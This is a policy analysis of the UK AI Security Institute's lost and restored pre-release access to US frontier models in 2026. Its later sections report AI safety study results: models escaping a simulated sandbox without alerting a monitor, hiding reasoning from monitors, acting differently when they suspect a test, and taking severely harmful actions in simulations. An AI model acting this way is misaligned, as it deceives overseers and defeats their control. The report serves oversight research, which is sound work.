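OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among 16 companies that made safety commitments in May 2024 at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) calls the commitments "voluntary". The companies agreed that their risk assessments should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators, the companies' "home governments" and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate".

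The Seoul commitments define a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States. AISI might count as an independent evaluator under the commitments, but otherwise it is on their list of evaluators only if the US government approves. A developer that withheld a model from AISI at Washington's request would therefore not clearly break the commitments.

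The companies may have been less open than they promised. They had agreed that if their approach to the commitments changed, they would "provide transparency on this, including their reasons". If Anthropic stopped giving AISI early access at the White House's request, it arguably owed the public an explanation, though it could reply that withholding one model is not a change of approach.

Each company also signed a memorandum with the British government in 2025. Dario Amodei signed Anthropic's in February with Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) says the two sides "will continue their research collaboration" through AISI to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The word "will" makes this a fairly firm promise, but it concerns research and does not mention unreleased models. Anthropic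 could withhold Mythos 5.1 and still keep the promise by studying the July incident with AISI.

OpenAI promised less. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, signed in July 2025, the collaboration "may include expanding the existing partnership" with AISI, for example through a new programme for sharing technical information. OpenAI described the memorandum as containing "non-binding commitments to explore" such steps.

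Both memoranda are "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". The last phrase leaves room for separate contracts, and AISI's access agreements with the developers could contain stricter terms. But the Cabinet Office did not accuse Anthropic of a breach when the company withheld Mythos 5.1.

### Outside testing in company policy and in law

Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), does not require the company to involve AISI before releasing a model. The version that took effect on 8 July describes the policy as a "voluntary framework". Its main outside check is a review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months rather than with each new model.

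Even that review is compulsory in only two cases. One is when a report covers models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the report that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, asks for a review. The reviewers comment on Anthropic's reasoning and do not have to test a model. Anthropic chooses them with the Trust's approval. AISI might qualify, but the selection rules do not mention it.

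On its voluntary commitments page, last updated on 23 July, Anthropic wrote that it collaborates with AISI and CAISI "for independent testing". Anthropic was describing its practice at the time and made no promise there about any particular model.

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. Anna Makanju, then the company's vice president of global affairs, cited it when OpenAI joined the Seoul commitments. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), she said OpenAI remained committed to "collaborating with other research labs, companies, and governments". She did not name AISI or promise tests before release.

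California and EU law probably did not give the companies a reason to insist on testing by AISI either. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new frontier model, but it does not specify which evaluators to use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for independent outside evaluation in many cases but does not reserve that work for AISI. Anthropic had four other outside testers for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, though this does not establish that their work was enough under either set of rules.

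### What Washington could do to a company that refused

The government had already used several forms of pressure by September, mostly against Anthropic. No report of the request mentions a threat to use them again.

| Means of pressure | Already used | Possible after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The June directive against Anthropic | A new directive about AISI, or the first against OpenAI |
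| Control over early customers | Limits on GPT-5.6; reported approval of both companies' cybersecurity partners, which the White House disputed | Rejecting or delaying partners as a punishment |
| Federal business | The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation of Anthropic | Lost contracts at other agencies, or similar treatment of OpenAI |

The June directive is the closest precedent for a refusal. David Sacks said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak in Fable 5 and that Amodei was less than cooperative. The government then "reluctantly" restricted the models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Amodei had argued in three phone calls with officials that the technique was not a jailbreak that would remove the model's safeguards.

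Sacks was defending the administration, and Anthropic has said the directive gave no specific details of the government's concern. But if his account is right, officials made a request, Anthropic disputed it, and an order followed. It would have had good reason to expect the same in September.

The Pentagon dispute also gave the White House something to offer Anthropic. Axios reported in May that officials were drafting guidance to let federal agencies bypass the designation and use new Anthropic models. A company hoping for that help would be reluctant to start another dispute. OpenAI had no such designation, but it could still lose government work and the goodwill it needed for its next launch.

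Control over early customers may have worried both companies more. If the White House could hold up their partner lists, it could delay revenue without issuing a legal order. Constantin argued in July that the administration had turned its voluntary request for early access into "something closer to a gating mechanism". Sharing a model with AISI brings in little or no money. It helps a developer find weaknesses and maintain relations with Britain, but a company would have had to weigh those benefits against the risk to a whole product launch.

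### Whether a refusal would have been lawful

No published American rule prohibited either company from giving AISI a new model. ONCD's request was not a law, the June executive order and the August framework were voluntary for developers, and Commerce had lifted its controls on Anthropic's models.

Some of the relevant documents are private, however. The August framework and the companies' updated agreements with CAISI might limit what participating developers can share. Commerce could also have sent another confidential letter like the one it sent in June. The reports describe a request, so a secret order is unlikely, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

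Critics of the administration's approach have mostly objected to the pressure behind its voluntary rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that Trump's team seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration had. RUSI put "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the early access in the June order. These criticisms are reasons to doubt that the companies felt free to refuse, but they do not show that the companies were legally required to comply.

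A lawful refusal might soon have become unlawful, because Commerce could have tried another letter with immediate effect, this time about AISI. Such a letter would have been easier to defend in one respect than the June directive's ban on every foreign national, because restricting one foreign agency would look more like Commerce's usual letters to chip companies about particular customers.

Commerce would have had more difficulty finding legal grounds if it had relied on the power it probably used in June, which covers activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. AISI tests whether models could help someone build such weapons so that developers can prevent it. Commerce might have argued that the tests could still expose dangerous information. A court might have rejected that argument, but a company would have needed time and money to find out.

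The companies also had options short of refusing. Either could have accepted the American review and then postponed its launch until AISI had finished its tests. That would have satisfied both governments but lost the company sales. A company could also have complied while publicly disagreeing, as OpenAI did in June. Neither company is known to have done so this time.

In October, The Straits Times described the reversal as letting American developers give Britain early access "without running afoul of" the Trump administration. That probably describes their position in September: they could legally share a model with AISI but risked a conflict with the White House if they did.

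### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Politico did not name it as a recipient of the request, although DeepMind had made Britain a more specific promise than OpenAI or Anthropic had.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind agreed to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", according to the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). The other two memoranda do not mention access to models. The DeepMind memorandum runs for 36 months, so it was still in effect in September 2026. But it does not define "priority" or promise access before release, and it is no more legally binding than the others.

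Google DeepMind had worked with AISI since November 2023 to test its most capable models, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). Isaac and Larter announced that the partnership would expand from testing into wider research, including ways to monitor a model's reasoning.

Google DeepMind's London headquarters gave it little legal protection from Washington. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, signed the memorandum, but the contracting party is Google LLC of Mountain View, California. Google is also the signatory to the Seoul commitments, so its home government under them is the American one.

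In practice, though, the US government would have found it harder to treat Google as it had treated Anthropic. An order like the June directive, which covered a company's own foreign employees, could have stopped many of Google DeepMind's London researchers from working on their own models. A request that concerned only AISI would not have had that effect.

Google released a new model while the request was still in force. On 30 September, six days after Politico's report, it gave its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a restricted group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It is unclear whether AISI had tested the model by then.

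The only sign that Google withheld any model is the word "reinstated" in Butcher's account of the October reversal, which included Google DeepMind's models. That word may just be loose wording.

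## What did Britain lose while access was withheld, and how did it react?

Britain's one well-documented loss was the chance to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it on 1 September. AISI may also have been unable to test four models that Anthropic and OpenAI released later that month. The most important of the four was Claude Opus 5.5, because it went on general sale and its underlying cyber abilities were at least as strong as Mythos 5.1's.

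### Which releases AISI tested

The table lists the main Anthropic and OpenAI releases from April to 11 October 2026. AISI may have tested models marked "Unknown", since it keeps much of its work private. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the model's outside testers, but the word "including" suggests there may have been others. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) describes that model as the first Sonnet with cyber safeguards.

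| Release in 2026 | When AISI tested it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | Before release | A minister's statement in the Commons, in Westminster Brief |
| GPT-5.5, April | Before release | OpenAI's system card has a section on AISI's tests of its cyber safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May | Unknown | Release date only: Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | Before release (safeguards) | Anthropic's statements in June |
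| Claude Mythos 5, 9 June | After release, in July; earlier tests unknown | AISI's incident report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June (limited preview) | By early August; tests before release unknown | Reports of the July incident |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 30 June | Unknown | Release date only: Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July | Unknown | Release date only: Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | Probably not before release | The safety chapters of Anthropic's system card name other testers |
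| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Not before release | Kelly and Jones, citing the Financial Times |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Before release | AISI's published results |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | Unknown | Anthropic names other testers |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | Unknown | Kelly links them to the request but does not confirm that OpenAI withheld them |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, by 28 September | Unknown | Constantin reports only the release |

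The gaps from May to July probably matter less than those in September. AISI chooses to test the models most likely to be dangerous, and Anthropic did not consider Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 an advance on its most capable existing models.

Opus 5.5, by contrast, met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card, according to Anthropic, so AISI would have had a strong reason to test it. There was probably time, since METR had access to the model for 10 business days, although it used them mainly to study whether Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research (METR, 2026).

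The 17 days that Cavanaugh and Camilleri count between the Politico and Telegraph reports are a poor measure of the loss. Only one release in the table, Sonnet 5.5, came out in that period. AISI still lacked Mythos 5.1 in late September, so it went without that model for longer. If access returned only with the reversal on 11 October, AISI was without Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days.

### What a later test cannot replace

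AISI can still do useful work after a launch, especially if the developer helps.

| Purpose of the test | Before release, with the developer's help | After release, with the developer's help | After release, as an ordinary customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix safeguards before users can exploit the gaps | Yes | No | No |
| Measure dangerous abilities with the filters off | Yes | Yes | No |
| Find jailbreaks | Yes, with inside information | Yes, with inside information | Yes, but probably more slowly |
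| Warn defenders before the model is in wide use | Yes | Only if the release is restricted | No |
| Examine the finished version | Not always | Yes | Yes, with the filters on |

The clearest benefit of early access is that safeguards can be changed before launch. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Computer Weekly that AISI worked with developers to find weaknesses and "fix them before they are widely used", and that it aimed to understand systems as they evolved, "not after the fact".

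This loss was limited for Mythos 5.1, because only vetted American organisations could use it. But on the same day Anthropic put Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter filters, on general sale. Anyone who got past the filters could use abilities that Anthropic considered too risky to sell openly. Anthropic's contractors found no general way past the filters, but AISI's red team might have found one.

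Access to a model without its safeguards depends more on the developer's cooperation than on whether the model has launched. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that developers and testers agree on names for three levels of access: black-box, grey-box and white-box. A black-box tester sends requests and sees only the replies, as a customer does. A white-box tester can examine the model's inner workings, and a grey-box tester gets something in between. AISI's work on Anthropic's filters in 2025 was roughly grey-box, because the testers could see the scores the filters gave each attempt. Anthropic could provide the same access after a launch, but AISI cannot buy it.

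The third loss was early warning for the people who defend British computer systems. Security experts widely cited the findings AISI published on Mythos Preview in April, according to The Star. AISI can also warn British security agencies privately. While access was withheld, it could not publish findings or give private warnings about Mythos 5.1 based on its own tests.

British defenders still had Anthropic's figures. In one test, Mythos 5.1 tried to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and produced a full exploit in 222 of 410 attempts. In another, which covered 228 open-source projects, the model had to find a flaw without hints and then exploit it. It took control of how the program ran on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and four for Opus 5, according to Anthropic. But it was no better than those two models at finding flaws. A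 defender could conclude that attackers with such a model would turn flaws into working exploits somewhat more often, but would not find many more of them.

All four cyber ability tests in the system card measure work on individual pieces of software. Unlike AISI's longer exercises, they do not show whether the model can link many steps into a complete attack, which a hospital or bank would also want to know.

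Some British companies could also benefit from Mythos 5.1 indirectly, through Claude Security, a product that uses the model to scan a customer's code for flaws and suggest repairs. Anthropic offered it to all customers of its Enterprise plan. This would have helped those companies repair their own software, but AISI would not have learned from it how dangerous the model would be if an attacker used it.

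### What a later test can still do

Testers can learn a lot about a model after its release. AISI's July test of Mythos 5 exposed attacks on outsiders that Anthropic's own tests had missed. Anthropic then tested Mythos 5.1 for the same behaviour. It took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to Ticong. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict behaviour in the real world. A British test would have been especially useful because Anthropic was measuring its own progress on a problem that an outsider had found. But AISI could have run that test almost as well in October as in August, since few people had the model between those months.

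Later testing can also correct earlier results from an unfinished model. AISI retested Mythos Preview, and the blogger thezvi noted in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the newer results were for the final version.

The White House request may not have caused all of the loss. Ticong reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after the July incident while it tightened containment and monitoring. If the pause covered AISI and was still in place in late August, the institute would have missed a cyber test of Mythos 5.1 even without the request, though it could still have tested the model in other areas.

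### Testing Fable 5.1 instead

AISI could use Fable 5.1 from the day of its release. Fable has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, so it is a reasonable substitute for some tests, but it is a very poor one for measuring cyber ability.

When Fable's filters flag a dangerous cyber request, most versions of the product pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. The filters triggered so consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests that Fable scored nearly the same as Opus 4.8, so Anthropic did not report Fable's scores separately. If AISI had run similar tests on Fable, it would mostly have measured Opus 4.8, which came out in May.

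As a partial exception, AISI could have directly measured Fable 5.1's ability to find flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Anthropic allows this use because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. Fable still blocks searching for flaws in compiled programs, a task Anthropic regards as more useful to attackers.

A tester can learn much more from Fable about the model's general behaviour. Anthropic ran its own tests of harmful requests, child safety and political bias without the extra filters, and wrote that the two names were interchangeable for most of that work. AISI could probably have used Fable to study honesty, persuasion and how the model acts as an agent. For example, a customer could check Anthropic's report that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often went along with instructions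 to state things it knew to be false.

The unknown entry for Opus 5.5 is the most important in the table. If Anthropic gave AISI an unfiltered copy, the institute had another way to recover what it had missed, because it could study cyber abilities at least equal to those of Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic did not, Britain had by late September missed its chance to examine two very capable models, one of them on general sale.

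### The British reaction

The government said little in public. The Financial Times reported in September that the Mythos 5.1 case had caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI, citing people familiar with the matter, according to Ticong. The Cabinet Office's reply mentioned only close cooperation with industry, but Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged in a public post that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model, as Stan reported.

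This caution had an advantage for Britain because AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies and Washington, and a public quarrel could have reduced its access further. But the caution also left the public without an official account of what AISI had missed.

Members of Parliament were already questioning the voluntary system before newspapers reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient or whether the government was considering new legal requirements. She also asked how confident the government was that developers tested their models properly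 before release, a question that AISI's exclusion made harder to answer.

Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan about AI regulation on 16 September. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September, the day before Politico's story, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This left open the possibility of a law but did not commit the government to any action.

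The letter also helps explain why Parliament initially reacted little to the request. Narayan referred to a hearing that Byrne planned to hold "when Parliament returns", so MPs were away when the news broke. The Telegraph had already reported the reversal by 13 October, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about their work with AISI. The hearing date is from the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

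Pressure for a law came partly from MPs in the governing Labour Party, including Onwurah, Byrne and Alex Sobel. According to Jones, Sobel was due to present a bill on 8 September that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes Conservatives and Liberal Democrats. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the committee called for a new oversight body "with teeth" on 14 September. Neither the bill nor the committee's report was a response to the White House request, which was still private.

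Among outside experts, Cavanaugh and Camilleri come closest to treating the loss as bearable. Writing in November, after access had returned, they call the threat to early access "a cause for concern", but argue that AISI has much to offer beyond pre-release testing and that doing less of that testing would free staff for other work.

### A legal right to test

The most direct remedy would be a law requiring developers to give AISI their models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of legal powers over access among ten gaps in Britain's system. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety.

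An earlier government response to a parliamentary committee had promised to place the institute "on a statutory footing", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The stated aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, a weaker step than giving it the power to compel them. By October 2025 the government sounded less interested. When a peer asked whether AISI would get binding powers, Baroness Lloyd replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted Sobel's bill, wants AISI to become an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards.

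The main objection to giving AISI legal powers is that companies would trust a regulator less. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should stay out of regulation to protect its standing as an independent technical body. A separate body could hold the legal powers while AISI did the testing, but this would protect AISI's relationship with companies only if they believed that AISI's findings would not lead to penalties.

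Jurisdiction is also a problem. The committee notes that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. A British law might still have helped against a request from Washington, because a company could have told the White House that it had a legal duty to share the model. It would have helped much less against an American export order, because the company could not have obeyed both governments and would probably have obeyed its own.

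### Testing as a condition of sale

Britain could instead ban developers from selling a model in the country until AISI had tested it. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a regulator that could set conditions for release, which would allow this. The Commons committee also identified two gaps, the lack of safety evidence before a model's release and the lack of any power to stop the release.

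Making testing a condition of sale would give a foreign company a reason to cooperate only if it wanted to sell the model in Britain. The rule would have covered Opus 5.5 but not Mythos 5.1, the one model that AISI is known to have missed, because Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. The main objection is that a developer might delay its British launch or skip the country, leaving British companies and security teams with older models than their competitors and attackers had. The rule would also be hard to apply to open models, which anyone can download.

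### British computing power and models

A third response is to depend less on American companies. A House of Lords committee had earlier urged the government to expand computing infrastructure and explore a "sovereign" British language model, according to SCL. The usual objection to building one is the cost. In a hearing published by the UK Parliament, the chair told a government witness that the committee had heard arguments about "the huge cost".

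AISI could not have learned anything about Mythos 5.1 from a British model. Such a model might have given British defenders a tool that Washington could not withhold, but only if it were nearly as capable as the American ones. More computing power would help AISI with open models, such as the Chinese model Kimi K3, which it can run on its own machines without permission.

### A wider role for AISI

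Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI make itself useful in ways that do not depend on early access. It could set standards for British companies that test AI systems, and it could research problems such as how to identify and trace the actions of AI agents. They also want the government to support Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use it. If Inspect became the standard tool, AISI would influence how others test models it cannot examine itself.

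They acknowledge the main difficulty, that AISI could overstretch its small technical staff. The plan would also need a political decision to widen the institute's remit beyond security research. It would reduce the damage from a future loss of access, but not the likelihood of one.

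## Why was the request withdrawn in October, and what access came back?

Nobody in the US government has publicly explained why the White House dropped its request. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. That is the best-supported explanation, although it comes from a single newspaper story. A wider change of policy in Washington may have helped. Early access came back, at least from Anthropic. AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before the company released it in November.

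### The Telegraph's report

The Telegraph reported on Sunday 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models, because the Trump administration had reversed its request not to share new models with AISI before release. Reuters relayed the story the same day but did not confirm it independently. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters (Rozen, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*).

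Accounts relaying the Telegraph's story do not identify its sources, the American official who made the decision, or the date of the decision. The reversal may have come days before the story. AISI was already testing new models on 12 October, according to the British government, and developers need time to set up that kind of access. But the only model the government named came from Google, which may never have received the request.

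None of these accounts mentions a condition. The most important one would be that AISI still has to wait for the US review, and the reports don't rule that out. Reuters described the withdrawn request as asking the companies not to share models before release. Lifting it would let AISI test before launch, but the US could still insist on testing first.

### What the two governments confirmed

The British government confirmed on the record that AISI had access, but not that the White House had changed its mind. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan wrote that ministers had worked with the developers and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release, and that AISI's scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.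 The Cabinet Office's press release from the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), also mentions the evaluations and the work with Washington.

"Retain" is an odd word because AISI's own director had said the institute lacked access to at least Anthropic's new model. Narayan probably chose it for diplomatic reasons, to avoid telling Parliament that Britain had lost anything or that the White House had backed down. It could also be accurate if most developers had never cut AISI off and only Mythos 5.1 was missing.

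The American side is not known to have publicly confirmed the withdrawal. The White House had not acknowledged the request on the record, so it had no public position to reverse.

### Lobbying by Narayan

The Telegraph reported that the White House restored access after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, according to Butcher. Kommersant relayed that the Telegraph also called the original decision a serious blow to Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plans to make Britain a leader in regulating AI. The British government therefore had a strong reason to lobby.

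Narayan confirmed in a statement that talks took place, and mentioned a gathering of leading AI developers that the King held at Dumfries House in Scotland and discussions at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Burnham was in New York on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. If the discussions about AISI happened during that visit, ministers were working on the problem before the public knew of it, which would also support an earlier date for the request.

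It is harder to tell whether the talks changed the decision. The Telegraph credited Narayan with a success the day before he gave a major speech. The timing suggests that someone on the British side briefed the newspaper, and that person would have had a reason to exaggerate the minister's role. The statement does not claim that lobbying persuaded Washington to reverse anything.

British lobbying had apparently failed in a similar case that summer. In June, Downing Street asked for an exemption from the American controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. US officials indicated that any relaxation would more likely apply globally, and Fable 5 did return worldwide on 1 July.

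In October Narayan was asking for an exemption for a single testing agency, which was much less than the June exemption that would have opened two powerful models to a whole country. The White House would have given up little by granting it. The June failure is therefore only a weak reason to doubt the Telegraph's explanation.

### The accord and the task force

Reuters interpreted the reversal as a sign of "a softer stance" by the administration on international AI safety efforts. Two events shortly before 11 October might support this interpretation.

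The first was a late-September agreement between Trump and American AI companies, which Butcher calls "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Early on 30 September, the Russian news site Vesti reported in a headline that the heads of American technology companies had signed an agreement with Trump on AI safety. Butcher describes the accord as self-regulation and links it to Trump's view that developers should largely police themselves. Neither account quotes the text or lists the signatories, so they don't show whether the companies promised anything about outside testing.

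The second was a statement on Friday 9 October by Trump's new AI task force, which said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to Rozen. Reuters presented this as a sign that Trump's opposition to binding safety requirements was shifting. But the story does not quote the statement and leaves out what counts as an incident, who receives the reports, what law makes them compulsory and what happens to a company that fails to report. If no law requires the reports, the statement may only express what the administration expects.

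The order of events fits a general softening of the administration's position. Trump mocked warnings about AI in a speech on 22 September, then signed a safety accord. Less than three weeks after the speech, his task force was asking for incident reports. AISI's access returned two days later, or at least the news of it came out then.

The connection is still weak. As reported, neither the accord nor the task force's statement mentions AISI or any other foreign tester, and both seem to concern relations between American companies and their own government. An administration could demand more information from developers for itself and still want the British to wait. The accord might even count against a connection, since a president who trusts companies to police themselves has less use for outside testers of any nationality. Alternatively, officials may have felt less need to control early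 testing once the companies had made promises to them directly, but no source reports that anyone in the White House reasoned this way.

Part of the "reversal" may also have been the request lapsing on its own. If developers only had to wait until the US government had finished testing, AISI could then receive each model without any change of policy. Gemini 4 Argon fits this pattern. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that Google said, when it announced the model on 30 September, that it was voluntarily giving the US government early access. AISI was testing the model by 12 October. This would also explain the word "retain", but not why the Telegraph reported that the decision changed after lobbying.

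A newspaper reported that Narayan's lobbying caused the withdrawal, and the minister confirmed the talks, so the lobbying probably contributed. The wider shift is a plausible background to the decision, but the evidence for it is mostly the timing of events.

### Narayan's speech and the cyber bill

Narayan (2026) gave the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* at Imperial College London on 12 October. He compared the present to 1833, when Britain created its first factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them, and he described AISI as one of the institutions that give the state such capability today.

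The comparison leaves out that the Factory Act of 1833 gave the inspectors a legal right to enter a mill, whereas AISI sees a model only if its developer agrees. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not announce a right of access for AISI. In the press release, he urged developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but there was no penalty for ignoring him.

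He did give AISI more work as part of Britain's preparation for its G20 presidency. It would take "a significant role" in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards, and was to publish a first list of priorities that afternoon. AISI was also helping the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department plan how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. It could do much of this work even if it lost early access again.

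The most readily available legislation was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, which covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Butcher, citing the Telegraph, had written that Narayan would announce amendments requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. In the statement itself, Narayan was more tentative, writing that the government was considering how to identify and report near misses, reduce AI risks across organisations, and share lessons from incidents.

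A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to help officials find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The detailed rules would follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry. The government also moved to restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Britain would still be able to pass incident information to the United States, which belongs to the Five Eyes.

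None of these proposals, as the government described them, would require a developer to give AISI a model. Officials would learn from incident reports what had already gone wrong at a hospital or a water company, but the reports could not replace testing before launch and would not have affected the September request.

### Which models AISI has tested since

AISI's publications in December are better evidence of restored access than the ministers' announcements. The table lists the main models at issue.

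| Model | What AISI had | Before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | A pre-release version with safeguards off | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | A version with cyber safeguards disabled | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Access by 12 October; version unknown | Unknown; vetted users had it from 30 September |
| "Derwent" (developer undisclosed) | The newest model in AISI's December study | Probably |
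| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | No known test | No |

Mythos 5.2 is the clearest case of restored access, because Anthropic had withheld its predecessor. AISI tested the model before launch with its safeguards off, although Anthropic had written in September that its blocking classifiers now had to stay on during external evaluations. Either the rule never applied to government testers, or Anthropic changed it or made an exception. It is not public how long AISI had the model before launch, or whether American testers had finished with it by then.

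"Derwent" is a code name. A developer has little reason to hide its connection with a model that customers can already use, so Derwent was probably still unreleased in early December. If so, at least one company was sharing a model with AISI well before launch.

### What AISI found in Mythos 5.2

AISI published results on Mythos 5.2 on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on AISI's testing of models before deployment. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reviewing the second model's actions and the reasoning it writes down while planning them. AISI studied how well such a monitor could catch a misbehaving model and found that several of the properties that make detection possible were weakening.

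One experiment tested whether Mythos 5.2 could escape a simulated sandbox without setting off a monitor that saw the model's actions but not its written reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the model's attempts escaped without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Derwent's rate was 32%.

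AISI's 45% figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused at the same rate in the least protected sandbox, about 16% of all its runs there ended in an undetected escape (45% of the remaining 36%). The 16% is a better measure of how often the model would escape undetected when told to, and the 45% is a better measure of how good it is once it tries. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

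Two other experiments examined the written reasoning that monitors rely on:

- AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can do this much work without writing it down leaves a monitor less to read.
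- AISI told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The finding applies only to models under explicit instructions, and the study gives no figure for how often they do it in ordinary use.

The result for GPT-6 Astra is not evidence of restored access, since AISI had that model before its release on 3 September.

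AISI also looked at whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. In 96% of cases in one evaluation, the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. Anthropic had reported in November that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

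AISI's number counts cases where the model considered that it might be in a test, while Anthropic's comes from looking inside the model for signs that this thought influenced what it did. A model could easily consider the possibility without acting differently. cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. An independent tester with early access could help to provide one, and AISI's experiments on monitored and unmonitored behaviour are a start.

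### OpenAI and Google

On 1 December, AISI published tests of two OpenAI models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. It has stronger defences than the corporate network that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into in April, and AISI did not plant a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

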